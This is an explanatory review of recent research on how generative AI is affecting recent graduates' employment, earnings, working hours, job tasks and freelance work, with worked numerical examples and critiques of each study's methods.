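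In *Graduating into Disruption*, Orr and colleagues then follow employment and earnings at fixed times after graduation. They report that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent for the most exposed graduates. Earnings fell partly because graduates went into lower-paying sectors. For example, if a fifth of them took jobs at $40,000 instead of $60,000, average earnings would fall from $60,000 to $56,000, or by nearly 7 percent, even if no employer reduced its starting salary.

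Tucker Smith of the Dallas Fed takes a position between these two in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (2026). Smith argues that AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people. This makes AI one cause of the weak graduate market, but not necessarily the main one.

Another Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired*, also attributes a fall in young workers' employment mainly to reduced hiring. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent in the most exposed combinations of industry and state over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. This age group includes many people without degrees, so the result does not show how much of the decline was among graduates.

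### Why the studies disagree

| | Fairlie and Wu | Orr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who | All recent graduates aged 22 to 25 | Recent graduates, by major |
| Outcome | Unemployment | Employment and earnings |
| Main comparison | Earlier summers, older graduates and young non-graduates | More and less exposed majors, before and after late 2022 |
| Result | No significant rise | Employment down 5 points and earnings down 13 percent for the most exposed |

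Both results could be right, because they measure different things. Suppose four graduates hoped to become accountants. One succeeds, one works in a café, one starts a master's degree and one is still looking for work. Only the last is unemployed. The café worker counts as employed but lowers average earnings. The student lowers the employment rate unless researchers exclude people in further study, as Fairlie and Wu do. AI could therefore make graduates' first jobs considerably worse with only a small effect on unemployment.

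Comparing recent graduates with other groups may also hide an effect of AI. If AI raised unemployment by 1 percentage point among recent graduates and by half a point among older ones, comparing them would show a rise of only half a point. Dominski, Boes and Lee did find rising unemployment among older graduates in exposed occupations. Using young non-graduates as the comparison group has a similar problem, because fewer of them now get jobs in call centres and offices.

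The measured rise in unemployment also depends on which years are compared. If graduates' summer unemployment were 6, 7, 8 and 8 percent from 2022 to 2025 and 8 percent again in 2026, the 2026 rate would be two points higher than in 2022, but only 0.75 points above the average of the previous four summers. A test for a jump in 2026 would find little, even though the market had become much worse since ChatGPT's release. This may also be why SIEPR's three-year increase of 1.6 points differs so much from Fairlie and Wu's result.

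The biggest difference is probably between graduates as a whole and those from the most exposed majors. If those majors account for a fifth of graduates, a 5-point fall in the employment rate of their graduates lowers the rate for all graduates by 1 point. If half of those affected look for work and the rest study or stop searching, unemployment among all graduates rises by about half a point. A rise that small would be hard to detect in a survey. In a sample of 1,000 recent graduates with 7 percent unemployed, the standard error of the unemployment rate is 0.8 points, before allowing for uncertainty in the estimates for earlier years.

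Fairlie and Wu examine exposure by occupation, which could reveal an effect that doesn't show in the average. But the CPS records an unemployed person's last job, and for a new graduate that job often has little to do with the career they are trying to enter. Exposure by major is a better measure for this group, though it is also imperfect, because majors with high exposure may lead to industries that were cutting recruitment for reasons other than AI.

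The evidence on what jobs graduates take is also mixed. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that the share of recent graduates in jobs that do not require a degree has risen only slightly in three years and was higher as recently as 2017. The Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* finds no sign of young graduates moving into occupations outside their field.

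Both findings could be consistent with the Census Bureau's evidence of moves into lower-paying sectors, because graduates can change sector without changing occupation. An accounting graduate who joins a school district instead of a bank may earn less but still works as an accountant, in a job that requires a degree. National averages could also miss a shift that mostly affects a few majors.

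## Working hours, part-time work and second jobs

If AI leads employers to cut hours instead of jobs, as originally hypothesised for graduates, the working week should get shorter in exposed occupations. Average hours alone can't show whether this has happened, because they can also change when the mix of workers changes, even if nobody's own hours do.

In an office where 80 people work 40 hours a week and 20 people work 20, the average is 36 hours. It rises to about 36.8 if five part-timers leave, or if every full-time worker works an extra hour a week.

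| | Full-time staff | Part-time staff | Average hours | Part-time share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 20 | 36.0 | 20.0% |
| Five part-timers leave | 80 | 15 | 36.8 | 15.8% |
| Five part-timers go full-time | 85 | 15 | 37.0 | 15.0% |
| Full-time staff work an hour more | 80 | 20 | 36.8 | 20.0% |

The part-time share and the number of full-time staff help to tell these cases apart.

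### Fewer part-time workers

These figures for US occupations come from Dominski and Lee's revision. Hours are the hours worked in the main job during the survey week, while part-time status depends on usual hours. The estimates are for all workers, per standard deviation of growth in AI exposure.

| | First half of 2023 to first half of 2026 | Placebo window |
|---|---|---|
| Average weekly hours | 0.20 (0.09) | −0.08 (0.07) |
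| Part-time share (percentage points) | −0.74 (0.25) | 0.00 (0.20) |
| Number of part-time workers (log points) | −7.34 (2.51) | 0.16 (2.17) |
| Number of full-time workers (log points) | −0.87 (1.43) | 0.47 (1.21) |
| Average hours of part-time workers | 0.10 (0.20) | −0.01 (0.13) |
| Average hours of full-time workers | 0.07 (0.07) | −0.12 (0.05) |

Average working time in exposed occupations rose by 0.20 hours (12 minutes) a week relative to other occupations, mostly because the part-time share fell by 0.74 percentage points. If full-time workers work about 20 hours a week more than part-time workers, that fall raises the average by 0.0074 × 20 = 0.15 hours, or 9 of the 12 minutes. Hours hardly changed within either group.

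It is harder to tell whether the part-timers left or went full-time. There were 20.9 million part-time and 126.6 million full-time workers in 2023, so if 7 percent of the part-timers had moved to full-time work, the number of full-time workers would have risen by only 1.2 percent. The estimate for full-time workers is too imprecise to confirm or rule out a rise that small, because it is compatible with anything from a fall of 3.7 log points to a rise of 2.0.

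In the regression on individual survey respondents, which adjusts for workers' characteristics, the probability of working part-time fell by 0.63 percentage points (0.27). Changes in those characteristics therefore don't explain all of the decline in part-time work.

In the raw figures, much of the gap comes from growth in part-time work in the least exposed occupations, where AI can do little. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the part-time share rose by 1.5 percentage points in the least exposed quartile and fell by 0.2 points in the most exposed. The number of part-time workers rose by roughly 760,000 in the least exposed quartile and fell by roughly 110,000 in the most exposed. These figures are weak grounds for saying that AI is eliminating part-time jobs.

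The estimate also weakens when Dominski and Lee compare occupations only with others in the same broad group, such as office support or construction. The fall in the part-time share is then 0.49 points (0.37), which is not clearly different from zero. Part of the original result may therefore reflect differences between these broad groups.

One finding does suggest that employers are offering too few hours. Among part-timers in exposed occupations, the share working part-time for economic reasons rose by 1.52 percentage points (0.71), compared with 0.17 (0.70) in the placebo window. People working part-time for economic reasons want full-time work, but their employer has cut their hours or they can't find a full-time job.

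The share of part-timers who want full-time work can rise even if their number does not. Suppose an occupation starts with 100 part-timers, 10 of whom want full-time work. After a fall of 7.34 log points, 93 part-timers remain. If 11.5 percent of them now want full-time work, that is about 11 people, while the number who prefer part-time work has dropped from 90 to 82. In this example, nearly all of the change comes from people who were content with part-time hours, either because they left or because employers stopped offering the jobs they wanted.

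### A possible dip before 2025

The fixed-effects regression, which uses every quarter since early 2023, shows almost the same fall in the part-time share, 0.78 points (0.28), but no rise in average hours, with an estimate of 0.01 (0.08). For individual respondents with the same characteristics, the hours estimate is 0.00 (0.07).

This is slightly odd, because fewer part-timers should have raised the average by about 0.16 hours. Perhaps other workers worked slightly shorter weeks, which cancelled this out. The discrepancy is only about two standard errors, so it could also be chance.

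There is some sign of shorter working weeks before 2025. The occupation estimate for that period is −0.25 hours a week (0.12), or 15 minutes, and the estimate for individuals with the same characteristics is −0.22 (0.11). From the start of 2025, the occupation estimate is −0.10 (0.09). This pattern may help explain why the first version of the study, which compared the winter of 2022–23 with the winter of 2024–25, found that hours had fallen in exposed occupations.

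The early dip is sensitive to when the data start, though. Before 2025, the exposure score in this regression changes only once, in the second quarter of 2023, so the estimate depends heavily on how the first quarter of 2023 differed from the seven that followed. Starting the data in the third quarter of 2021 gives seven quarters before the change, and the estimate for the period before 2025 shrinks to −0.05 hours (0.08).

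Results by age also differ between the two methods. In the fixed-effects regression, only workers aged 50 to 64 had clearly shorter hours, at −0.36 (0.12), or about 22 minutes a week. In the three-year comparison, their hours barely changed, at −0.04 (0.13), while hours rose by 0.29 (0.10) for workers aged 30 to 49. Neither graduates nor non-graduates had clearly shorter hours over the three years, with estimates of 0.23 (0.13) and 0.16 (0.10).

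### Second jobs

People whose hours fall may take a second job to make up the lost pay. A rise in second jobs could therefore be a sign of shorter hours in main jobs, but people also take second jobs because rents go up or extra work is easy to find.

Dominski and Lee (2025) reported some evidence that second jobs had become more common in exposed occupations among certain groups of workers, but their data were very noisy. The share of workers with a second job fell by an average of 0.23 percentage points across occupations over the two years, while changes in individual occupations ranged from a fall of 30 points to a rise of 78. Such extreme changes are implausible and come from occupations with a handful of respondents. The regressions gave larger occupations more weight, but second jobs are uncommon enough to be hard to measure even in those.

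The revision reports the change in the share of workers with a second job for six groups, again per standard deviation of exposure growth:

| Age | Non-graduates (percentage points) | Graduates (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | −0.08 (0.30) | 0.86 (0.68) |
| 30 to 49 | −0.35 (0.31) | 0.44 (0.42) |
| 50 to 64 | 0.56 (0.37) | 0.69 (0.52) |

None of the six estimates is clearly different from zero, but all three for graduates are positive. Averaging those three, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives a rise of about 0.6 points with a standard error of 0.3, against 0.0 (0.2) for non-graduates. This treats the groups as independent, and the pattern was picked out after seeing the results, so it is at most a reason to look again when there are more data.

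If graduates are taking second jobs, they do not seem to be making up for large cuts to hours in their main jobs. Counting hours from all jobs, rather than only the main one, changes the hours estimates by less than ten minutes a week in every group. Among young graduates with a second job, hours in that job fell by 1.91 (0.84), whereas one would expect them to rise if people were replacing lost work.

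### Time diaries

CPS respondents report their working hours from memory, and many give a round number. The American Time Use Survey, which recruits people from households that have finished the CPS, is more detailed because each respondent describes the previous day activity by activity. Jiang and colleagues used these diaries from 124,385 people aged 16 to 65 between 2004 and 2023, excluding the technology sector.

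Weekly hours are the hours worked on the diary day multiplied by seven. Someone who worked eight hours that day counts as working 56 hours a week, and someone who had the day off counts as working none. This is fine for averages over large samples, but it makes small samples noisy. The average is 35 hours a week, with a standard deviation of 30.

Jiang and colleagues estimated the effect of ChatGPT by comparing about 8,100 time-use diaries from 2022 and 2023, adjusting for people's characteristics and occupation and for changes by state and industry. The working week grew by 3.75 hours more for workers at the 75th percentile of exposure to generative AI than for those at the 25th, and leisure fell by 3.85 hours more. The standard error on the work estimate is about 1.5 hours, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7 hours.

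An extra half-day of work a week within a year of ChatGPT's release is hard to believe. Jiang and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which a third of respondents' organisations had adopted generative AI in 2023. If the whole effect came from a third of workers, each of them would have had to work about 11 more hours a week.

The CPS shows nothing similar. Its regression starting in 2021, which also spans ChatGPT's release, is compatible with a rise of at most 0.11 hours, or 7 minutes, per standard deviation of exposure before 2025. Evening emails, which diaries might capture but people might forget when they answer the CPS, are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

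The diary sample also includes unemployed people, who count as working no hours in their last occupation. If some of them find jobs, average hours rise even if no employed person works longer. This can't explain much of the result, because about 9 in every 100 people would have to move from unemployment into a 40-hour job to add 3.75 hours to the average. Chance is a more likely explanation for at least part of it, because the two-year sample is small and noisy.

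The longer comparison is more convincing, although it mostly covers older kinds of AI. Jiang and colleagues used a language model to rate how closely about 9,000 highly cited AI patents matched the tasks of each occupation, which gave each occupation an exposure score that changes every year. Between 2004 and 2023, people at the 75th percentile of exposure worked 2.25 hours a week more than people at the 25th. Some of this gap exists because occupations differ in other ways, and it fell to 1.15 hours when Jiang and colleagues looked only at changes within occupations. The results were similar when they excluded unemployed people and when they looked only at workers paid by the hour.

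### Why the diaries show longer days

Jiang and colleagues tested their three explanations separately: more valuable hours, closer monitoring and weak bargaining power.

A language model classified each patent as complementing or replacing the work of an occupation. People in occupations at the 75th percentile for how much AI complements rather than replaces their work worked 2.8 hours a week more than those at the 25th percentile. They also earned more per hour. This fits the idea that people work more when their time is worth more, but another explanation may be that well-paid professionals work long hours anyway and have jobs that AI patents tend to complement. Within occupations, the link with hours was weaker but still present.

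Jiang and colleagues used the pandemic to test the monitoring explanation. When offices closed in 2020, many employers began to use software to track staff at home. The study scored 65 occupations that people could do remotely by how much AI could help to monitor each one. After 2020, weekly hours rose by 2.2 more in occupations at the 75th percentile of this score than in those at the 25th. Self-employed people, who have no boss to monitor them, showed no such rise. That comparison is the best evidence for the monitoring explanation, though only about a tenth of the survey's respondents are self-employed, so an effect on them would be harder to detect.

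The third test looked at bargaining power, which workers have more of where many employers compete for them. Complementary AI was associated with fewer extra hours where this competition was stronger. The reduction was 0.75 hours on one measure of competition and 2.9 hours on another, but only the 2.9-hour estimate is clearly different from zero.

The extra work mostly replaced socialising, relaxing and other leisure away from screens. Workers in exposed occupations also rated their employers lower on the job-review site Glassdoor, both overall and for work-life balance, but by less than 0.03 points on a five-point scale.

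The main estimates adjust for education but do not separate graduates from non-graduates, so they cannot show which group's working days got longer. Jiang and colleagues found larger increases for women than for men, and some evidence of the same for younger workers compared with older ones.

### Where the saved time goes

Surveys of AI users estimate how much time AI saves. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. They asked respondents to pick their main tasks from a list and say how AI had changed the weekly time each one took. They also asked respondents to rate their current output, taking their output before using AI as 100.

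In the week before the survey, 37.4 percent of workers had used generative AI in their job. These users reported working 3.8 percent less time, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Averaged across all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4 percent, or 34 minutes.

Time savings varied widely among users. About half reported almost no change, while some saved more than 20 percent of their time. On average, about 70 percent of a user's savings came from a single task. Savings were largest for data analysis and problem-solving, at nearly 12 percent. A few tasks, such as handling customer complaints, took longer with AI.

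Suh and Oh found almost no relationship between time saved and output, with a correlation of 0.008. They concluded that workers take the gains mainly as leisure on the job, meaning breaks and idle time.

The paper's figures only partly support this. Users' on-the-job leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of their time at work, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. If 36 of those hours were active work, a saving of 3.8 percent would be about 1.4 hours. The extra leisure would then account for less than half of the saved time. Some of the rest may have gone into shorter days, or people may have given slightly inconsistent answers.

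The low correlation is also compatible with a rise in output. It means only that people who saved more time did not report larger increases in output than people who saved less. If every user produced 10 percent more regardless of how much time they saved, the correlation would still be zero. All of these answers depend on people's guesses about how long a task would have taken without AI, which may be badly wrong.

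In this survey, people with a four-year degree were 12.8 percentage points more likely to use AI than people who had finished only high school, holding occupation, income and other characteristics constant. Among users, graduates saved 0.9 percentage points more time (standard error 0.57), but this difference is not clearly different from zero. A degree therefore seems to matter more for whether people use AI than for how much time they save with it. Korean workers use generative AI about twice as much as American ones, so the total saving in the US was probably smaller at the time.

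### From saved minutes to paid hours

The US data are good enough to rule out one possibility, which is that workers simply go home earlier by the amount of time they save. In US surveys, one standard deviation more exposure growth goes with 15.9 percentage points more workers using generative AI. If each of these extra users saved an hour and a half a week, as in Korea, and left work that much earlier, average hours would fall by

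0.159 × 1.52 = 0.24 hours

The CPS estimate for the average hours of full-time workers is 0.07 (0.07), with a range from −0.07 to 0.21 hours. The implied fall of 0.24 hours is well outside that range. This figure is rough because it uses the time savings of Korean workers and assumes that hardly anyone used AI at work in early 2023. But even if American users saved only half as much time, the implied fall of 0.12 hours would still be outside the range.

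Studies of AI adoption have also tended to find little change. Dominski and Lee (2025) cite economists who had found limited or no significant effects on the labour market, even though experiments had already shown productivity gains. These economists include Humlum and Vestergaard, who study Danish workers.

One reason is that paid hours measure how long people are at work rather than how hard they work. A clerk who finishes early and spends the last half hour on a personal phone is still likely to report a 40-hour week. The employer still pays for 40 hours and may not know about the spare time. Workers have little reason to mention it if the result is lower pay or more work.

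Employers who notice that a task takes less time can raise their expectations. A manager who learns that a monthly report now takes two hours instead of four may ask for it every fortnight. The clerk then spends as much time on reports as before, and the customer or the manager gets the benefit. Suh and Oh suggest that many Korean workers have a fixed amount of work, which would give them no reason to produce more unless an employer changed the target.

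Few employers would also rewrite a contract or a shift pattern to save an hour and a half a week, which is 18 minutes a day. In an insurance office of ten people who all use AI, the savings come to 15 hours a week, less than half of one person's job. It takes about 26 such users to free up a full 40-hour week, or about 71 workers if only some of them use AI and the average saving across all of them is 1.4 percent.

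At a large employer, small time savings can easily add up to whole jobs. In a call centre with 260 users, saving each of them 18 minutes a day would be equivalent to ten full-time jobs. Sending everyone home 18 minutes early would be unpopular with hourly staff, who would lose pay, and would save nothing on staff with fixed salaries. Leaving the next ten vacancies unfilled would save ten wages and require no negotiation. The savings could therefore reduce hiring while existing employees' hours stay the same.

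## Changed tasks, changed roles and project-based work

Under the original hypothesis, many graduates would keep working but in altered or project-based jobs. Researchers have measured this part of the hypothesis least. It covers three changes, any of which can happen without the others. An underwriter at the insurance office might spend less time drafting letters and more on disputed claims, which changes the tasks but not the job. The manager might advertise the next vacancy as a combined underwriting and claims post, which changes the role. Or the manager might end the underwriter's permanent post and pay the same person per file, which turns the job into contract work.

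### Tasks within a job

*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, mostly conducted in the first half of 2024. Twelve percent used generative AI at work. Twenty-four percent said technology had removed some of their tasks, and 34 percent said it had created new ones. The questions about tasks covered all technology, including things like a new booking system.

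AI users were 13 percentage points more likely than comparable non-users to report that tasks had been removed from their jobs, and 10 points more likely to report new ones. AI didn't necessarily cause these changes. Firms may buy AI software as part of a reorganisation already under way, and people whose jobs are changing anyway may be the quickest to try it.

To separate AI's effect from this kind of selection, Henseke uses a shift-share design. It predicts AI use from two things over which an individual worker has little influence:

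predicted AI use = exposure of the occupation × AI use in the rest of the country's workforce

Suppose clerks have an exposure score of 0.6 and sales staff 0.2, and that 25 percent of workers use AI in one country and 5 percent in another. Multiplying the two gives predicted use of 15 percent for clerks and 5 percent for sales staff in the first country, a gap of 10 points. In the second country the figures are 3 and 1 percent, a gap of 2 points. If AI changes people's tasks, clerks should also report more task change than sales staff, and the difference should be larger in the first country. Comparing the gaps between countries cancels out permanent differences between occupations and national trends.

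Henseke applies this to 344 combinations of country and broad occupation, counting only people who use a computer at work. The table shows how many more workers per hundred report a change when AI use is 10 percentage points higher.

| | Tasks removed | Tasks created |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.9 (0.7) | 6.5 (0.6) |
| Adjusted for occupation and country | 0.3 (0.9) | 2.1 (1.0) |
| Shift-share design | −2.5 (1.3) | 1.0 (1.6) |
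| Expected if AI caused the whole gap between users and non-users | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The last row follows from the individual answers. If using AI makes a person 13 percentage points more likely to lose tasks, then 10 more AI users among every 100 workers would mean 1.3 more people losing tasks.

Henseke concludes that early AI use had no detectable effect on tasks. The evidence for this is fairly good for removed tasks. If AI caused the entire gap between users and non-users, the expected estimate would be 1.3, which is outside the range of two standard errors either side of the actual estimate (−5.2 to 0.2). The gap therefore probably has a lot to do with who adopts AI. For new tasks, the design is too imprecise to show whether AI had an effect. The estimate of 1.0 is exactly what one would expect if AI caused the entire gap, but the range of −2.3 to 4.3 also includes zero.

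The design also doesn't cleanly separate the effects of AI from those of other software. Countries where many people use AI tend to be more digital overall, which could change office jobs more than others. When Henseke adjusts for how many people work from home, exposure and national AI use predict who uses AI much less well, which suggests that the prediction partly reflects digitalisation.

Other early evidence is mixed. In Denmark, about 8 percent of chatbot users reported entirely new tasks. In an experiment that Henseke cites, Microsoft's Copilot assistant reduced the time people spent on email but did not change the number or mix of their tasks. Palagashvili testified to the US Senate in 2026 that firms noticing effects on tasks use AI far more often to support workers than to replace what they do.

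### More changes of activity in the US

All of the European interviews took place before reasoning models and agents. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) uses US data up to the first half of 2026. The Current Population Survey (CPS) doesn't list each person's tasks, but interviewers ask people who have kept the same employer since the previous month whether their work activities have changed. Between 2012 and 2026, an average of 1.1 percent a month said yes, regardless of their occupation's exposure to AI. From about 2025, the rate rose noticeably faster in the most exposed occupations, where AI could speed up at least three quarters of the tasks.

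The unemployment rate for workers in these occupations has risen by 1.4 percentage points since late 2022, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 points in other groups, mainly because unemployed workers took longer to find jobs. Those with jobs also changed employers less often. Ahn and Carollo interpret this as people changing what they do within their jobs rather than moving to new ones.

The hiring slowdown could explain some of the changed activities. If an employer doesn't replace someone who leaves, the remaining workers have to take over that person's work. They would then report new activities even if AI had not changed any tasks.

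The group is also small, at 4 percent of the labour force. The CPS interviews perhaps 2,000 of these workers in consecutive months, and about 20 of them would normally report a change. Ahn and Carollo reduce the noise by averaging the rate over twelve months, but noise could still explain part of the recent rise.

Neither study reports task change by education. The most exposed US occupations include clerical jobs as well as software development, so the rise in changed activities could have happened among workers with or without degrees. Henseke does report AI use by education. Among European employees in the same occupation, the chance of using AI rose with each standard deviation of exposure by 3 to 4 percentage points more for people with tertiary education than for others. Tertiary education here includes short courses below a bachelor's degree. Graduates therefore probably have more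 opportunity to change how they work, but this doesn't show that their tasks have changed more.

### Rewritten job adverts

Employers describe a role when they advertise it, so job postings are a good place to look for changes in roles. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* uses a sample of 9.4 million US postings from January 2021 to June 2025. One language model extracted between three and ten tasks from each posting, and another classified each task by whether AI could at least halve the time it takes. This gives each posting its own exposure score from 0 to 1, rather than one score for a whole occupation.

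The average score can fall because employers advertise fewer exposed jobs, or because they list different tasks for the same kind of job. Here a "kind of job" is a combination of occupation, industry and seniority. Let w be its share of all adverts and E its average exposure, with 0 for 2021 and 1 for a later quarter. Then

change in average exposure = Σ(w₁ − w₀)E₀ + Σw₀(E₁ − E₀) + Σ(w₁ − w₀)(E₁ − E₀)

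The first sum measures reallocation between kinds of job, the second measures redesign within them, and the third is an interaction that arises when both happen at once.

Suppose half of all adverts are for analysts, with an exposure of 0.6, and half are for shop assistants, with an exposure of 0.2. The average is 0.40. Later, analysts make up only 40 percent of adverts and their exposure has dropped to 0.5, so the average is 0.32. Reallocation accounts for −0.04 of the change, redesign for −0.05 and the interaction for +0.01. The study adds up the sizes of these parts regardless of sign, which in this example gives shares of 40, 50 and 10 percent. The actual shares since the third quarter of 2023 are:

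| Adverts | Reallocation | Redesign | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| Junior | 60% | 18% | 22% |
| Intermediate | 48% | 45% | 7% |
| Senior | 71% | 24% | 5% |

Redesign lowered exposure, so employers were asking for fewer of the tasks that AI can do. This is the best evidence that they are redesigning roles, but average exposure fell only slightly in total, from 0.404 before ChatGPT to 0.389 afterwards. If redesign caused two fifths of that drop, it lowered the average by 0.006. In adverts with seven equally important tasks, that equals replacing one exposed task with an unexposed one in about one advert in 24.

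The tasks listed in job adverts can also change when the work stays the same. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) cites research by Wiles and Horton showing that adverts drafted with AI are more generic, so the listed tasks could shift if more employers now draft them this way.

The results by seniority do not reliably show differences by education, because a trainee accountant usually has a degree and a senior warehouse supervisor may not. About 87 percent of the adverts are also classified as intermediate only because they contain no clear wording about seniority.

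### Who does the work inside a firm

Employers can also change roles by reassigning exposed work, for example by giving junior analysts' tasks to more experienced colleagues. To detect this, researchers need to separate changes inside firms from the growth and decline of whole firms. Suppose a software company, which has most of the exposed jobs, adds 10 percent to every kind of staff, while a retailer, which has most of the less exposed jobs, cuts every kind by 10 percent. Across the two firms, exposed jobs grow and less exposed jobs shrink, even though neither firm has changed its mix of staff.

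*Across the Atlantic*, by Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, compares occupations within the same firm in the same month, using online résumé data on large employers in the US and the European Union from January 2021 to October 2025. One step above entry level, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 5.3 percent in the US and 4.0 percent in the EU, relative to the least exposed fifth. At entry level, the declines were about 3 percent in both.

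Much of the apparent shift of junior work to experienced staff came from differences between firms. Employment at associate level, one step above junior, grew by 10 percent in the US and 17 percent in the EU, with faster growth in more exposed occupations. When Bagnoli and colleagues removed firm-wide changes, most of this advantage disappeared or became a small disadvantage. The same happened to the apparent boom in exposed senior jobs.

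The decline among junior staff remained after the adjustment, but the choice of exposure score may exaggerate it. Bagnoli and colleagues measure exposure through the tone of news coverage about AI and particular tasks. They preferred this score to the usual ratings partly because it matched job losses more closely in a trial on the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index. In that trial, the gap in junior employment between the most and least exposed fifths was 10.5 points with the news score and 3.9 with the standard one. Choosing a score this way makes a link between exposure and job losses more likely to appear.

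The study counts people in roles, so it doesn't show what tasks those roles now involve. It also breaks down results only by seniority, not by education.

### From jobs to projects

If employers are generally turning permanent jobs into projects, demand for freelancers should rise, because employers need people to carry out the projects. Falling demand would count against such a shift.

The test is imperfect because AI can also do work that clients used to buy from freelancers. If AI replaces 30 out of 100 freelance projects while employers turn 10 permanent jobs into new projects, demand still falls to 80. An underwriter who returns to the insurance office as a contractor would not need to advertise on a freelance platform either. Falling demand is therefore better evidence against a large, general shift to project-based work than against a small one.

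*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses firms' spending records from the expense-management company Ramp to study demand for freelance work. All the firms in the sample had bought work through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in early 2022. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of these firms' total spending that went to the marketplaces fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that had bought freelance work in the second quarter of 2022 bought none in the same quarter of 2025.

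Stevens then compares firms by how much they had relied on freelancers before ChatGPT. The share of spending on freelance marketplaces fell by 15 percentage points more among the firms that had relied on freelancers most than among those that had relied on them least, and the share spent on AI rose by 0.8 points more. Stevens calculates that the heaviest users of freelancers spent 3 cents more on AI for each dollar they stopped spending on freelancers. The next-heaviest users spent 30 cents more. This tenfold difference between neighbouring groups suggests that neither figure is a reliable estimate of what it costs to replace a freelancer.

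Some of this decline would have happened without AI. A firm that spent unusually large amounts on freelancers in spring 2022 may have been in the middle of a large project, and its spending would drop once the project ended. Stevens acknowledges that the heaviest users were spending even more in late 2021, so their decline may have begun before ChatGPT. The sample also leaves out firms that first hired freelancers after 2022, so it can't show whether new buyers made up for the lost ones.

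Platform data include new buyers, and they show a decline too. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), who work for OpenAI and Upwork, compared Upwork postings with how people use ChatGPT. From the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. The overall decline is hard to reconcile with employers generally moving work from permanent staff to projects.

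AI only partly explains which projects disappeared. In 43 of 63 categories of work on Upwork, the share of postings changed as it would if clients were using ChatGPT instead of freelancers. Either people used ChatGPT heavily for that work and its share fell, or they used it little and the share rose. The other 20 categories showed the opposite pattern, including six whose share grew despite heavy ChatGPT use.

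Earlier studies found changes in the same direction. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of freelancers in Bangladesh, cites Demirci and colleagues, who found that job posts for writing and coding fell by 21 percent relative to more manual work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Posts for image creation fell by 17 percent after image generators arrived. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites work by Teutloff and colleagues in which demand for writing and translation dropped most for short-term jobs. If employers were splitting permanent jobs into short projects, demand for short-term work should have fallen less than demand for other work.

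Freelance markets probably react to AI sooner than ordinary employment does. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* describes Upwork as a spot market for short projects and argues that conventional employment statistics may miss the early effects of AI. A client who no longer needs a copywriter can stop posting jobs without dismissing anyone or paying severance. For the same reason, a 21 percent fall in freelance posts cannot be used to predict what will happen to salaried writers.

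The projects that remain may be getting broader. Upwork clients who ask for AI skills or tools set budgets about 52 percent higher than those of other postings in the same category and month. Their postings contain slightly more tasks, in combinations that clients rarely requested before generative AI. For example, a client might want one person to write a marketing campaign, produce the video and automate the emails. But these postings are for a specialised kind of work, so the higher budgets don't show that AI has made ordinary projects larger or better paid.

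### Degrees in the freelance market

None of these studies of freelance demand compares workers with and without degrees. Siddiq and Zhang come closest. They followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026 and tested how well profile information (education, past jobs, portfolio, client ratings and self-descriptions) predicts how much work a person gets.

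After ChatGPT's release, the predictive importance of all this fell by about 7.8 percent in the most exposed categories relative to a category with no exposure. The importance of price rose by 1.1 percent, and clients moved towards cheaper freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang suggest that AI makes different people's work more alike, so clients have less reason to pay for a strong background.

Education is only one item in the profile, so the effect of a degree alone is unknown. The researchers also used profiles as they stood in March 2026, which excludes anyone who had closed their account by then. Still, the results give graduates little reason to think their qualifications would protect them if their jobs turned into freelance work. The platform is also global, so an American graduate may compete with equally qualified people who charge much less.

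### What official surveys record

Freelance platforms cover only a small part of contract work. Researchers depend on household surveys for the rest, but the monthly CPS records whether someone is an employee or self-employed, not whether the job is permanent. It records an analyst employed for a six-month project the same way as a permanent colleague with the same occupation and hours. The CPS comparisons by Dominski and Lee therefore cannot test whether graduates' jobs are becoming temporary.

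In an occasional supplement to the CPS, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks people whether they expect their job to last, and whether they work as independent contractors, on call, or through a temporary-help agency or contract firm. It ran the supplement only seven times between 1995 and 2023, with a twelve-year gap after 2005. Independent contractors made up 6.9 percent of workers in May 2017 and 7.4 percent in July 2023. The pandemic fell between those dates, and ChatGPT was available for only the last eight months, so the increase can't be attributed to AI.

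*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* separates full-time from part-time job adverts, but not permanent from temporary ones. Its closest measure of temporary work is the share of junior adverts that are for internships, which rose from 10.2 to 11.9 percent after ChatGPT's release. That might mean employers are offering beginners less permanent work, but internships are a small and unusual part of the market.

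Self-employment is easier to study with the CPS. Ahn and Carollo find that it is most common among workers with low AI exposure in industries that have adopted a lot of AI. This finding compares levels, so it doesn't show whether self-employment is spreading. There appear to be no published estimates of how AI exposure has changed self-employment or temporary contracts among graduates compared with non-graduates.

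Europe has better data for such a test. Every quarter, the EU Labour Force Survey records employees' occupation, education and whether their contract is permanent or fixed-term. Researchers could use it to check whether fixed-term contracts have spread faster among graduates in exposed occupations since 2022. The results might not apply to the US, where most employers can dismiss permanent staff easily and so have less reason to use fixed-term contracts.

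## Whether AI explains the differences

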